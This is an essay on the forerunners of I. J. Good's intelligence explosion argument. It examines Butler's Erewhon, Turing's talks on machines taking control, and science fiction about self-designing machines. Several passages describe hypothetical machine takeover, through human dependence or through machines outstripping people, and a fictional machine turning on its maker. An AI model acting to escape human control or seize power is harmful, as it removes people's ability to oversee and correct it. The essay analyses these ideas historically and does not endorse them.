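# Precursors of the intelligence explosion idea: Butler, Turing, von Neumann and Ulam

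## What is the intelligence explosion, and what would count as an earlier version of it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. It starts when machines become able to design better machines, which can then design better ones still. The British statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009) named it. Later writers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself or its successors and each improvement helps produce the next.

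Good was not the first to think that machines might overtake people. The English writer Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. Alan Turing, a mathematician and founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control. In the late 1940s John von Neumann, another mathematician and computer pioneer, described machines that build machines more complex than themselves. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend, wrote of a coming "singularity" in human affairs. People often credit one or another of the four with having Good's idea before he did. Whether any of them had it depends on exactly what the idea is, so we should start with Good's own text.

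### The argument of 1965

Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* gives the argument for an intelligence explosion in one short paragraph. Most of this long paper is a theory of how overlapping groups of neurons in the brain might hold memories and meanings, and how an artificial neural network might do the same.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beats everyone only at chess doesn't qualify, and neither does one that is merely cleverer than the average person at everything. His next premise, which hardly anyone would dispute, is that designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be a better designer of machines than any human engineer, and Good concludes that it could design even better machines.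 He says there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

If the machine surpasses us at every intellectual activity, it must surpass us at design, because design is one of them. But a machine that designs better than any human may still be unable to design something better than itself. Good seems to assume, without saying so, that if people could build something much cleverer than themselves, a much better designer should be able to build something cleverer still. This is plausible, especially since the definition says the machine can "far" surpass us. But it supports only one round of improvement, and an intelligence explosion requires many.

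Suppose that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and let I₁ be the intelligence of the first machine, I₂ that of the machine it designs, and so on. Good gives a reason to expect that I₂ is greater than I₁. But if each gain is half the size of the one before, the machines improve forever without ever exceeding I₁ + 2(I₂ − I₁), so there is recursive self-improvement but no explosion. Good's argument for an explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly as the machines get better, and he doesn't argue for this premise.

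One of the two objections Good deals with comes from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answers that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. So he had in mind both a line of successors and a single machine that keeps rebuilding itself, and the modern term covers both.

The other objection came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the explosion. He granted that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the price, though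 he gave no calculation for that figure.

Good was unsure whether the intelligence explosion would be beneficial. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later he estimates the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, but adds that this value could be positive or negative and that the human race might become redundant. He thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

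### Four claims that are easy to run together

Talk of machines overtaking us tends to mix up four different claims:

- Machines come to surpass humans.
- Machines take control of human affairs. Call this machine takeover; the route does not matter.
- Technical progress accelerates towards a break, after which life cannot go on as before.
- Machines design better machines, so that improvement feeds on itself.

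Only the last of these claims describes recursive self-improvement, which is what makes Good's argument distinctive. One claim could easily be true while another is false. Machines could surpass people while human engineers went on designing every new model. People could hand power to machines less intelligent than themselves, because it was convenient or they could no longer manage without them. Technology could speed up for centuries with humans doing all the inventing. And machines could design better and better machines while remaining perfectly obedient, as Good's proviso requires.

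Good's paper contains all four claims in some form, but uses them differently. He starts from a machine that surpasses humans by definition. He mentions takeover only as a danger that the machine's docility would avert. He does expect a break, since he says the explosion will transform society in an "unimaginable way", but he infers this from machines designing machines rather than from the history of technology. So predicting that machines would rule us is not enough to anticipate Good. The later sections test Butler, Turing, von Neumann and Ulam against these four claims.

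### The lecture at IBM

Good made an earlier attempt before the 1965 paper, in a lecture on 17 December 1958 at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good recalls that IBM had asked for an evaluation of the Perceptron, a network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to make a machine that forms its own concepts. Most of the lecture is about the Perceptron, but the last page discusses what would happen if this kind of research succeeded.

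Good says that once someone has designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", it can design an even better one. At this point, he says, an "explosion" will clearly occur. He expects machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that people no longer need to work. Whether the result is a Utopia or the extermination of the human race will depend, in his view, on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing will be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

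In the lecture's argument, the machine only has to be good enough at design, whereas in the later paper it has to beat every human at everything. In one way the lecture's version is better, since design ability is the only ability the loop uses. The 1965 definition makes the deduction neater but requires a more extravagant starting point. As a safeguard, people in the lecture give the machines an aim, while in the paper they hope the machine will tell them how to control it.

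In the lecture, Good also said that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". The term is familiar from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction dies out below a certain mass and sustains itself above it. Von Neumann had used the same phrase in 1949 about machines that build more complex machines. If Good was right, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The short transition depends entirely on his guess that machines below the threshold are of little use. He also guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (about 13 to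 30 years), if it came within the next hundred years at all.

Another passage in the lecture, well before the explosion, also bears on self-improvement. Good defines an organisation with an aim as learning if it changes its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method for changing the procedure is itself a procedure, which Good labels type II, and experience can improve that one too, "and so on". A single system improving its own means of improvement looks a lot like what people now call recursive self-improvement. Good never connects this idea to the explosion, which in the lecture comes about entirely through the design of new machines.

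### Whom Good cited

In the 1965 paper, Good cites three of his own works in the sentence about the intelligence explosion. The earliest is a 1951 review of a book by the physicist D. R. Hartree, and the next is the IBM lecture. The last is a chapter called "The social implications of artificial intelligence" in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that Good edited with two colleagues. (Good's list dates the anthology 1963, but IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* gives 1962.) Good therefore traced something in that sentence back to 1951, the year of Turing's remarks about machines taking control. It is hard to tell which part, because the sentence contains several claims and Good cites the works for the whole of it with "see for example".

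The full list has 108 numbered entries, including 29 of Good's own works, but none for Butler, Turing, von Neumann or Ulam. Good says that he lists only items mentioned in the text, so their absence reflects the text itself. The IBM lecture does cite von Neumann, on how to get reliable behaviour out of unreliable components. That topic is unrelated to an explosion, but the citation shows that Good knew some of von Neumann's work on automata by the end of 1958.

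### Did Good get it from Turing?

Of the precursors, Turing is the most likely to have influenced Good directly. Good arrived at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, on 27 May 1941 and spent about two years in Hut 8, the section that attacked the German navy's Enigma cipher. Turing headed the section when Good arrived, and Good served as his main statistician. After Turing left Hut 8, Good kept visiting him to play Go. Good told Banks that they had discussed "the possibility of machine intelligence and automatic chess". They kept in touch after the war, and Zabell (2023) notes in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that Turing read the 1946 first draft of Good's book on probability.

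They had the opportunity to share this particular idea, but there is less evidence that they did. In an interview some fifty years later, Good mentioned thinking machines and chess, but not machines that design machines. When Good explained to Banks what had provoked the 1965 paper, he named the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Those account well for the theory of the brain that fills most of the paper, but less well for the explosion argument, whose validity does not depend on whether the machine has neurons.

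The missing citation doesn't show that the idea arose independently. A conversation over a game of Go leaves nothing to cite, and people forget where they learned things. Good told a story about the statistician George Barnard that shows how unreliable this kind of evidence can be. During the war, Good described to Barnard a method Turing had developed for codebreaking, which weighed evidence piece by piece as it arrived. Good remembered even which piece of furniture they had been standing next to, but Barnard didn't remember the conversation at all.

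The same story is also a reason to be careful about inferring influence from similar ideas. Barnard was already using essentially the same method to choose between batches of manufactured goods, and the statistician Abraham Wald had arrived at it in America. Three people had the idea at about the same time, and none of them got it from the others.

Good's silence about Turing does suggest, though, that he didn't think of the explosion as Turing's idea, because Good was generous with credit. According to Zabell, he was always careful to acknowledge Turing's statistical ideas, even while secrecy rules obliged him to hide their origin in codebreaking. His 1950 book, for example, credits Turing with a unit for measuring evidence but presents it as a borrowing from acoustics. In the 1965 paper, Good credits Max Newman, who had also been his boss at Bletchley, with a remark made in private nearly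 twenty years earlier about mathematicians using a computer as "rough paper". Good could still have been wrong about the source of the explosion idea. He told Banks that "questions of anticipation are often difficult" when explaining how often he had been on one side or the other of them.

### One line, separate entries

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser posted on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), contains a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. It runs from Butler in 1863 to 1993 and includes von Neumann (1948–49), Turing (1951) and Good (1959), along with some plays and novels. It has no entry for Ulam.

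The headings in Muehlhauser's list distinguish ideas that could be mistaken for a single idea developing over a century. Turing's entry is for a "potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover". The intelligence explosion appears under Good's entry, where Muehlhauser describes it as one mechanism by which such a transition could happen. This distinction seems right, because one can expect machines to outstrip us quickly and then take over without having any view about what makes it quick. Von Neumann's entry is labelled "precursor idea to intelligence explosion", and Muehlhauser thinks he came very close to stating the intelligence explosion idea.

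The timeline is weaker as evidence of who learned from whom, because its dates are compatible with either influence or independent discovery. In the introduction, Muehlhauser writes that the ideas grew and changed as they "passed from mind to mind", which suggests a chain of influence. In a comment under the post, he says the history also interests him because it might help show how often people reach such conclusions independently.

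## What did Samuel Butler and other writers before computers say about machines surpassing humans?

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) wrote the first piece in Muehlhauser's timeline while farming sheep in New Zealand. He had sailed there in 1859 instead of becoming a clergyman like his father, and soon after arriving he read Charles Darwin's new book, *On the Origin of Species*. In December 1862 the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his dialogue defending Darwin. On 13 June 1863 it printed a letter signed "Cellarius", in which Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines.

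Butler wasn't quite the first to connect machines with evolution. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, quotes an 1860 review by the botanist Asa Gray, who explained natural selection by imagining that boats could breed. Butler instead used evolution to ask where machines were heading.

### The letter of 1863

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler traces the progress of machines from the lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time. He thinks they have advanced so far, and so much faster than plants or animals, that he counts them as a new kingdom of life. In his account, plants developed out of minerals, animals followed plants, and machines came next, though we have seen only their "antediluvian prototypes". He wants somebody to sort machines into genera and species and to look for vestigial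 organs, such as the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad foot that kept the hot bowl off the table.

Butler then asks what sort of creature will succeed us as ruler of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He says people keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will do for machines what intellect has done for us. Eventually, he expects, we will be the inferior race. He emphasizes the machines' strength and their calm, since they will feel no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience. He never says they will be better than us at inventing things.

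People will survive as domestic animals, standing to the machines as the horse and the dog stand to us. Butler thinks we will probably be better off that way. The machines will need us to feed them, repair them and help at the birth of their young, so they will treat us kindly, as we treat our livestock. (He adds that our eating meat has made animals happier on the whole, which is hard to read with a straight face.)

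Butler's 1863 letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against machines. He argues that more people spend their lives tending machines every day, so machine supremacy is only a question of time, and that every machine should be destroyed at once. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves our servitude has already begun. In his account, machines were already taking over in 1863, even though none could think, because people could no longer do without them.

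### What makes the machines better?

In Butler's letter, people direct the improvement of machines. He says that "subservience to the use of man" has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among living things. People keep and develop the useful designs and drop the rest. In his note on the tobacco pipe, he adds that human selection works more promptly than nature's, though it makes mistakes. That would explain why machines advance so quickly, but it makes their progress depend on human judgement. In Good's argument, progress depends on how capable the machines already are, because each machine designs the next.

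Butler comes closer when he discusses reproduction, though he contradicts himself. He first says that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands". A few sentences later he allows that they may develop reproductive organs, since people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He also notes that machinery already helps to produce machinery, "often after its own kind". Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, had already marvelled at "machines making machines" in his 1844 novel *Coningsby*.

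A machine can make another without improving its design, though, as when a lathe cuts the parts for another lathe. If machines could reproduce by themselves and their offspring varied, a line of them might improve as animals did, without any machine understanding the process. Butler's letter allows for this as a very remote possibility. Such evolution would have no designer, whereas in Good's argument the improvement comes from the machine's own skill at design.

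In about 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described how machines might evolve without human breeders. In a talk to a Cambridge discussion club, he imagined a machine full of wheels, joined by bands that tightened whenever two wheels turned together, so that it learned by association. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he then supposed that the machine might make others like itself with slight accidental differences, and that those best at finding fuel would last longest. A very powerful one might "discover laws that we have not yet attained to". Marshall also suggested it might dig for coal in new places, but he didn't describe it building a better machine. The talk stayed unpublished until 1994, so it is unlikely to have influenced Good or the other precursors.

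### Machines as limbs

Two years after the letter, Butler argued against it in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-thoughts"), an essay he sent to the *Press* after returning to England. Referring to himself as "a previous correspondent of this paper", he wrote that it was a mistake to follow that correspondent in treating machines as creatures and expecting them to triumph over us. R. A. Streatfeild included the essay in his edition of Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

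On the new view, machines are extra limbs. Humans, unlike other animals, can choose to alter their bodies, and they have been adding to them since some early ape picked up a stick. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. The rich count as more highly developed organisms than the poor because they can attach more limbs, and the Rothschilds are therefore the most astonishing organisms yet seen.

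This essay contains more of a feedback loop than the letter it rejects. Butler says the mind grew because the body grew. Hands and tools gave people more to handle and understand, and each generation grows up among the inventions of the last: "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". So tools improve the people who invent more tools. Without new limbs, by which he means tools, he thinks human society would be about as fixed as that of ants. He also says the change in our physical powers is "greater and greater" every century, which sounds like accelerating progress. But people still do all the inventing, and Butler predicts no break in human affairs.

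Butler didn't settle on this view. On 1 July 1865, four weeks before the essay appeared in Christchurch, a London paper called the *Reasoner* published "The Mechanical Creation", his expanded version of the original letter. He then expanded it again for a novel.

### The Book of the Machines

In *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a hidden country where people have banned most machinery. Chapters 23 to 25 give his translation of the treatise that persuaded them to ban it. Turing later mentioned the novel when he spoke of machines taking control.

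The first of these chapters, *The Book of the Machines*, starts with consciousness. Anyone who had seen the earth as a ball of hot rock would have thought that consciousness could never arise there, yet it did. Machines have little consciousness now, but so do molluscs, so this doesn't rule out machines developing more later. The treatise then argues that if plants and other apparently mechanical things are partly conscious, the higher machines may already have the germs of consciousness. If those things aren't conscious, then humans descended from things with no consciousness at all, and conscious machines could descend from today's in the same way.

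The author fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines "are becoming something very different", not any machine that already exists. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, points to what machines have done in the last thousand, and asks what they will become if the world lasts another twenty million. His argument doesn't require progress to accelerate, only that machines keep improving much faster than humans for long enough, and he sees no prospect that human powers will keep up. He is also less trusting than Cellarius was. Some people may hope to rule the machines by moral influence, but he doesn't think it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense.

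The machines gain power without having to plan it. People want comfort and profit, so they build the machines that serve them best, come to need them, and end up working to maintain them. The machines go from servants to masters in steps too small to notice. In a passage that *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes, the treatise's author accuses the machines of exploiting our "grovelling preference" for material comfort over the life of the spirit.

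He also has a better answer on reproduction. No machine needs to copy itself whole, because machines can reproduce as a society, with some kinds making others, much as plants rely on bees. He sees "no limits to the results of accumulated improvements" if machines pass them down the generations. Human breeders still drive the improvement, as they did in 1863. In the same passage, man spends "an incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on making machines breed better, so the "no limits" phrase is not the forecast of runaway growth it could seem out of context.

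The treatise persuades the country, and the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in nearly three hundred years. Its author admits that the advanced machines of his day are harmless in themselves. He wants them destroyed because of what they will become, and because people can still stop them.

### Did Butler mean it?

Some early reviewers thought Butler was making fun of Darwin. They took him to mean that Darwin's reasoning must be wrong if it shows that steam engines will inherit the earth. Butler denied this in a preface to *Erewhon*, writing that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He hinted that the chapters on machines were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and that he had a book other than Darwin's in mind, but he wouldn't name it.

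In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, Samuel Butler says that the target of his chapters on machines in *Erewhon* was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler defends Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. Samuel Butler calls the idea that machines will supplant us an "obviously absurd theory". He first developed it "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. He had kept quiet about the target partly because the book was already as unorthodox as he dared to make it, and partly because explaining the joke would spoil it.

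Butler admired Darwin and had a motive to soothe him, so he may have tidied up his intentions after the fact. Still, he volunteered the explanation while the novel was officially anonymous, and it fits chapters that pile up analogies until even a potato in a cellar has "low cunning". His letter is better evidence than the modern headlines. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* repeats a claim that Butler "later came to publicly embrace his position", but he told Darwin that the position was absurd. *Babbage Meets Darwin* takes the treatise to represent Butler's own thinking because it grew out of his essays, which is also hard to reconcile with the letter.

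If Butler believed either view, it was probably the one that machines are extra limbs. In 1901 he wrote that treating machines from this "different point of view" had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit*, which he still thought sound. Although he was joking, part of his warning still holds, because people can lose control to tools they depend on whether or not those tools resemble animals.

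### Machines that repair and design themselves

The idea of machines improving themselves, which is missing from Butler, had appeared sixteen years before his letter. In "The Age of Machinery," an 1847 article in an American religious paper, the *Primitive Expounder*, R. Thornton described a new calculating machine worked by a crank. Thornton feared that it would harm schoolchildren by sparing them mental effort, but also wondered whether such machines, once perfected, might work out how to "remedy all their own defects" and then produce ideas that no human could grasp. Such a machine would improve through its own thinking and surpass humans as a result. Thornton raised the question only in passing, perhaps as a joke, and it covers only one round of improvement, since a machine that has removed all its defects has nothing left to fix.

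In 1891 the American writer Wilford Hall gave a similar idea as an example of something nobody would believe. Arguing that life needs a creator, he said that no inventor builds a machine and expects it "to evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself".

Some science fiction writers imagined machines designing their own successors. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), Taylor and Dorin pick out S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), in which machines come to design their own offspring. John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) goes further. In the year 2538, machines do all the work, and most of the two million people left play games. Invaders arrive with a ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines pool centuries of research in a new brain, F-1, which they finish in a day. F-1 builds a smaller and more powerful machine,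 F-2, but wrecks its own generators doing so. F-2 decides that F-1 isn't worth repairing, because "my type is better", and absorbs its metal. It then builds a mind of pure force. The first attempt turns on F-2, which has to destroy it. The second drives the invaders away, but by then only two humans are left alive.

This is nearly Good's process, with each machine designing a better one, but the machines still get their crucial ideas from a man named Roal. His musings on the hydrogen atom set F-1 to work, and his talk of a machine made of "pure, living force" gives F-2 its last project. The series also stops with the beings of force. They fill the solar system after 125,000 years, but Campbell doesn't mention them building anything better. The machines don't take over either, and they fight for humanity to the end. Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine" is closer to Good's process. In it, a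 race on a distant planet has a thinking machine make better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after the race so well that its people decay, so it leaves for their own good.

In 1965 Good found it curious that people made "this point" so seldom outside science fiction. He had just written about the last invention and the machine's docility, so he may have meant either the explosion or the problem of control. On the explosion, the writing from before computers supports him. Thornton mentioned the idea only in an aside and Hall only scoffed at it, while Wright and Campbell wrote whole stories about it. Even in 2018 Taylor and Dorin, who searched mainly in English, knew of no serious scientific work on self-designing machines. Campbell, however, has the improvement happen because the plot needs a weapon, while Good tried to show that it would follow from the machine's abilities.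 On control Good was less right, because a Christchurch newspaper had printed a piece raising that problem a century earlier.

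## Why did Turing expect machines to take control?

Turing cited *Erewhon* when he told a radio audience that machines would one day take control. He gave the talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", in about 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. Jack Copeland explains in his introduction to the talk that a guest spoke each week and a panel then discussed what they had heard. The regular panellists included Max Newman, who had been Good's boss at Bletchley and was now professor of mathematics at Manchester, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. The exact date of the talk seems to be uncertain, and King's College, Cambridge, which holds the typescripts, dates them only to "c. 1951".

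The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the text in 1996, and the biography by Turing's mother, Sara, may have included it in 1959. Both dates are later than Good's IBM lecture of December 1958, so if the talk influenced that lecture, it didn't do so through print.

### A machine with a schoolmaster

Turing argued, against the common view, that you could make a machine think for you, provided it learned from experience. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it, choosing its experiences so that it grew into something more elaborate.

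The learning machine Turing describes keeps a record of everything that has happened to it, in order. It also keeps "indexes of experiences", which let it look up similar past situations, what it did then, and whether the result was good or bad. A teacher marks results as good or bad using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. When the machine has to choose, it consults the indexes and does what worked before.

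Precedents can conflict. Suppose the machine playing a board game finds three similar positions in its memory, and attacking worked in two of them but failed in the third. A crude rule would be to follow the majority and attack. Turing also wanted a random element in the choices, so that a machine's experiences would not completely determine what it did.

Turing expected crude rules to do well enough at first. But he thought that late in its education the machine would probably have investigated the rule of choice for itself and might arrive at a much better one. It would then be using what it had learned to improve the way it learns. Good described the same process in his 1958 lecture but added "and so on", while Turing described only one such improvement.

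### From outstripping to control

In the last paragraph of the talk, Turing assumes "for the sake of argument" that such machines are possible and considers the consequences of building them. He expects opposition on religious grounds and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, though he thinks the intellectuals are probably mistaken because they will have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines are saying. Once machine thinking has started, he says, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing therefore concludes that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as *Erewhon* had suggested.

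Turing doesn't explain why immortality and conversation matter, but both fit the learning machine he has just described, which improves as its record of experience grows. When human experts die, most of their experience is lost and their pupils have to start again, but a machine's record could keep growing. Conversation would let machines learn from each other's records, so their schoolmaster's knowledge would no longer limit what they could learn.

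These conversations involve some feedback, since a machine with sharper wits makes a better partner for the next one. But Turing doesn't say that the gains build on each other, and no machine in the passage designs a better machine. People have sharpened their wits by talking to one another for thousands of years without rapidly becoming a more intelligent species.

The weakest step in Turing's argument is from machines outstripping us to machines taking control. He says "therefore", but the only reason he gives is that the machines will be cleverer, and clever people don't automatically rule over stupid ones. He may have mentioned *Erewhon* to supply the missing reason, since Butler's machines gain power through people's dependence on them. Cleverer machines would presumably make people more dependent, as people got used to asking the machines for advice and then to following it. This argument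 is reasonable, but Turing doesn't make it explicitly.

Turing is also vague about when machines would take control, saying only that it would happen "at some stage". He expects them to outstrip us soon after machine thinking begins. In his timeline, Muehlhauser credits Turing with the idea of a possibly rapid transition to machine takeover, but Turing attached that speed to machines outstripping us, not to their taking control.

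### Machines that work on themselves

Turing had come closer to Good's argument a year earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposes his test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Much of it answers objections, including the claim that a machine can never be the subject of its own thought. Turing replies that when a machine is solving an equation, the equation is in some sense its subject matter, and that a machine could be its own subject matter in the same sense. People might use it to help in "making up its own programmes", or to predict what would happen if they altered its structure. It could also observe the results of its own behaviour and change its programmes to achieve some purpose more effectively. He calls these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

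A machine that can predict the effects of changes to itself, and then make those changes, has much of what it needs to improve itself repeatedly. Turing doesn't take the idea that far. The changes serve "some purpose", which could be playing better chess, and he doesn't suggest that they will make the machine better at changing itself. He turns to storage capacity once he has answered the objection.

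Later in the paper, Turing considered how to build a machine that could pass the test. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of programme a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to write a much simpler programme, like a child's mind, and teach it. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his teaching was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

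Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compares this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expects it to be faster because the experimenter is intelligent and doesn't have to wait for random mutations. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

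This is very close to what Good needed for his intelligence explosion. If intelligence speeds up the search for better minds, a more intelligent experimenter should speed it up further, and a machine could eventually take over the experimenter's job. The explosion follows if the machine keeps producing better experimenters. But Turing's experimenter is always human, as are the breeders who do the selecting in Butler.

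Another remark in the paper sounds like Good's intelligence explosion if taken out of context. Mathematical logic shows that any given machine will fail on certain questions, and some people concluded that human minds must be superior. Turing answers that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, and "there might be other machines cleverer again, and so on". He is comparing possible machines and doesn't suggest that any of them builds the next.

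### The super-critical mind

The other passage that resembles Good's argument concerns an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer could only do what we know how to order it to do. In Turing's restatement, someone puts an idea into a machine, which responds a little and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

He then offers a second analogy, an atomic pile (an early name for a nuclear reactor). A neutron that enters a pile below a critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. Above that size, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thinks that most human minds are "sub-critical", because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are "super-critical", so one idea may lead to a whole theory. He asks whether a machine could be super-critical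 too.

Turing gives no numbers, but they are easy to supply. Suppose that every idea prompts *r* further ideas on average. One idea from outside then leads to *r* ideas in the first generation, *r*² in the second, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the expected total, including the original idea, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

For *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, and for *r* = 0.9 it is 10. For *r* = 1.1 the total grows without limit. The fiftieth generation alone has 1.1⁵⁰ ideas on average, or about 117, which brings the total so far to nearly 1,300. So a small difference in how readily one idea suggests another can determine whether a mind soon runs out of ideas or keeps having them indefinitely.

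The number of ideas within one mind grows explosively here, but the ability to have ideas, which *r* measures, stays the same. A super-critical mathematician could fill notebooks for a lifetime without getting any better at mathematics. In Good's explosion the ability itself increases, which in these terms would mean that some ideas raise *r* or show how to build another machine with a higher *r*. Turing could have made that connection by imagining a super-critical machine whose ideas were about designing machines, but he didn't. Good also used the term "critical size" in 1958, but he meant the size at which a mechanical brain would start to be really useful.

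Turing didn't put much weight on the analogy. He says it is one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

### Turning off the power

The BBC's Third Programme broadcast another talk by Turing, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May 1951. According to Copeland's introduction to the talk, Turing mainly wanted to defend the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. Other speakers in the series had been discouraging. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) quotes the physicist Douglas Hartree telling listeners that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Turing agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but he pointed out that we may not know what we are doing when we give the orders, or what their consequences will be.

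In the same talk, Turing asked where we would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than we do. Even if we could keep the machines in a "subservient position", for example "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He said the pig or the rat might also supersede us one day, but we don't worry about that because we have lived with them for a long time without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could certainly give us anxiety.

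Here Turing distinguishes being surpassed by machines from being ruled by them. Machines could be more intelligent than people while people could still switch them off, and he thinks that this alone would be humiliating. In the heretical talk he goes further and expects the machines to take control, but he doesn't mention switching them off and never explains why that would stop working.

### Was he joking?

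Some readers think Turing was making fun of people who feared machines. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, points out that newspapers of the 1940s were already warning that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". She reads Turing's response as "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge", and thinks he almost welcomed the prospect of humanity being taught a lesson. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, goes further, describing Turing as a voice of sanity who satirised utopians and dystopians alike.

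Turing was certainly joking in places. He jokes that intellectuals will keep their jobs by struggling to understand the machines, and in 1950 he advises people who find thinking machines too dreadful to contemplate to seek consolation in the transmigration of souls. In his introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered Turing reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. But Gandy also called the paper "propaganda", meant to make philosophers and scientists take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. Turing could have found the paper funny and still believed what he wrote in it.

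The pig and the rat are harder to explain as mockery. The blog post treats this line as a punchline and takes the citation of *Erewhon* as a sign of irony, but Turing cited *Erewhon* in the other talk. In "Can Digital Computers Think?" he uses the animals to argue that everyone accepts another species could in theory overtake us, and that we ignore the possibility only because it would take millions of years. Machines might do it much sooner, so we can't dismiss them for the same reason. The post quotes Turing's word "remote" but leaves out "not astronomically remote" and his mention of anxiety. It also appeals to the slow progress of AI since 1952, an argument that might have seemed fair in 2018 but looks weak now.

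Proudfoot quotes "not astronomically remote", but she also combines the two talks. In her account, Turing says that superior machines will almost certainly come within the next millennium, if at all, "and then" that we should expect them to take control. The thousand-year timeframe comes from one talk and the prediction that machines will take control comes from the other, where he gives no date and expects machines to outstrip us soon after they begin to think.

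A reference to *Erewhon* would not prove that Turing was joking. Butler told Darwin that he himself was, but readers in Turing's day could take the chapters on machines seriously. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950 and later called the chapters "disturbingly prophetic". It describes Turing's own attitude as irony, though "not without a point".

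Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reads Turing's vision of the future as a warning against putting humans at the centre of everything, and stresses his fear that powerful people would undermine intelligent machines. Turing did suspect that experts and intellectuals would resist such machines. In 1947 he predicted that the experts who programmed computers might refuse to let machines take over their work, and would defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In 1950 he wrote that the wish to believe in human superiority was probably strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking most. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) connects this suspicion to the test. Turing wanted ordinary people as interrogators, partly because he thought experts would be biased against the machine.

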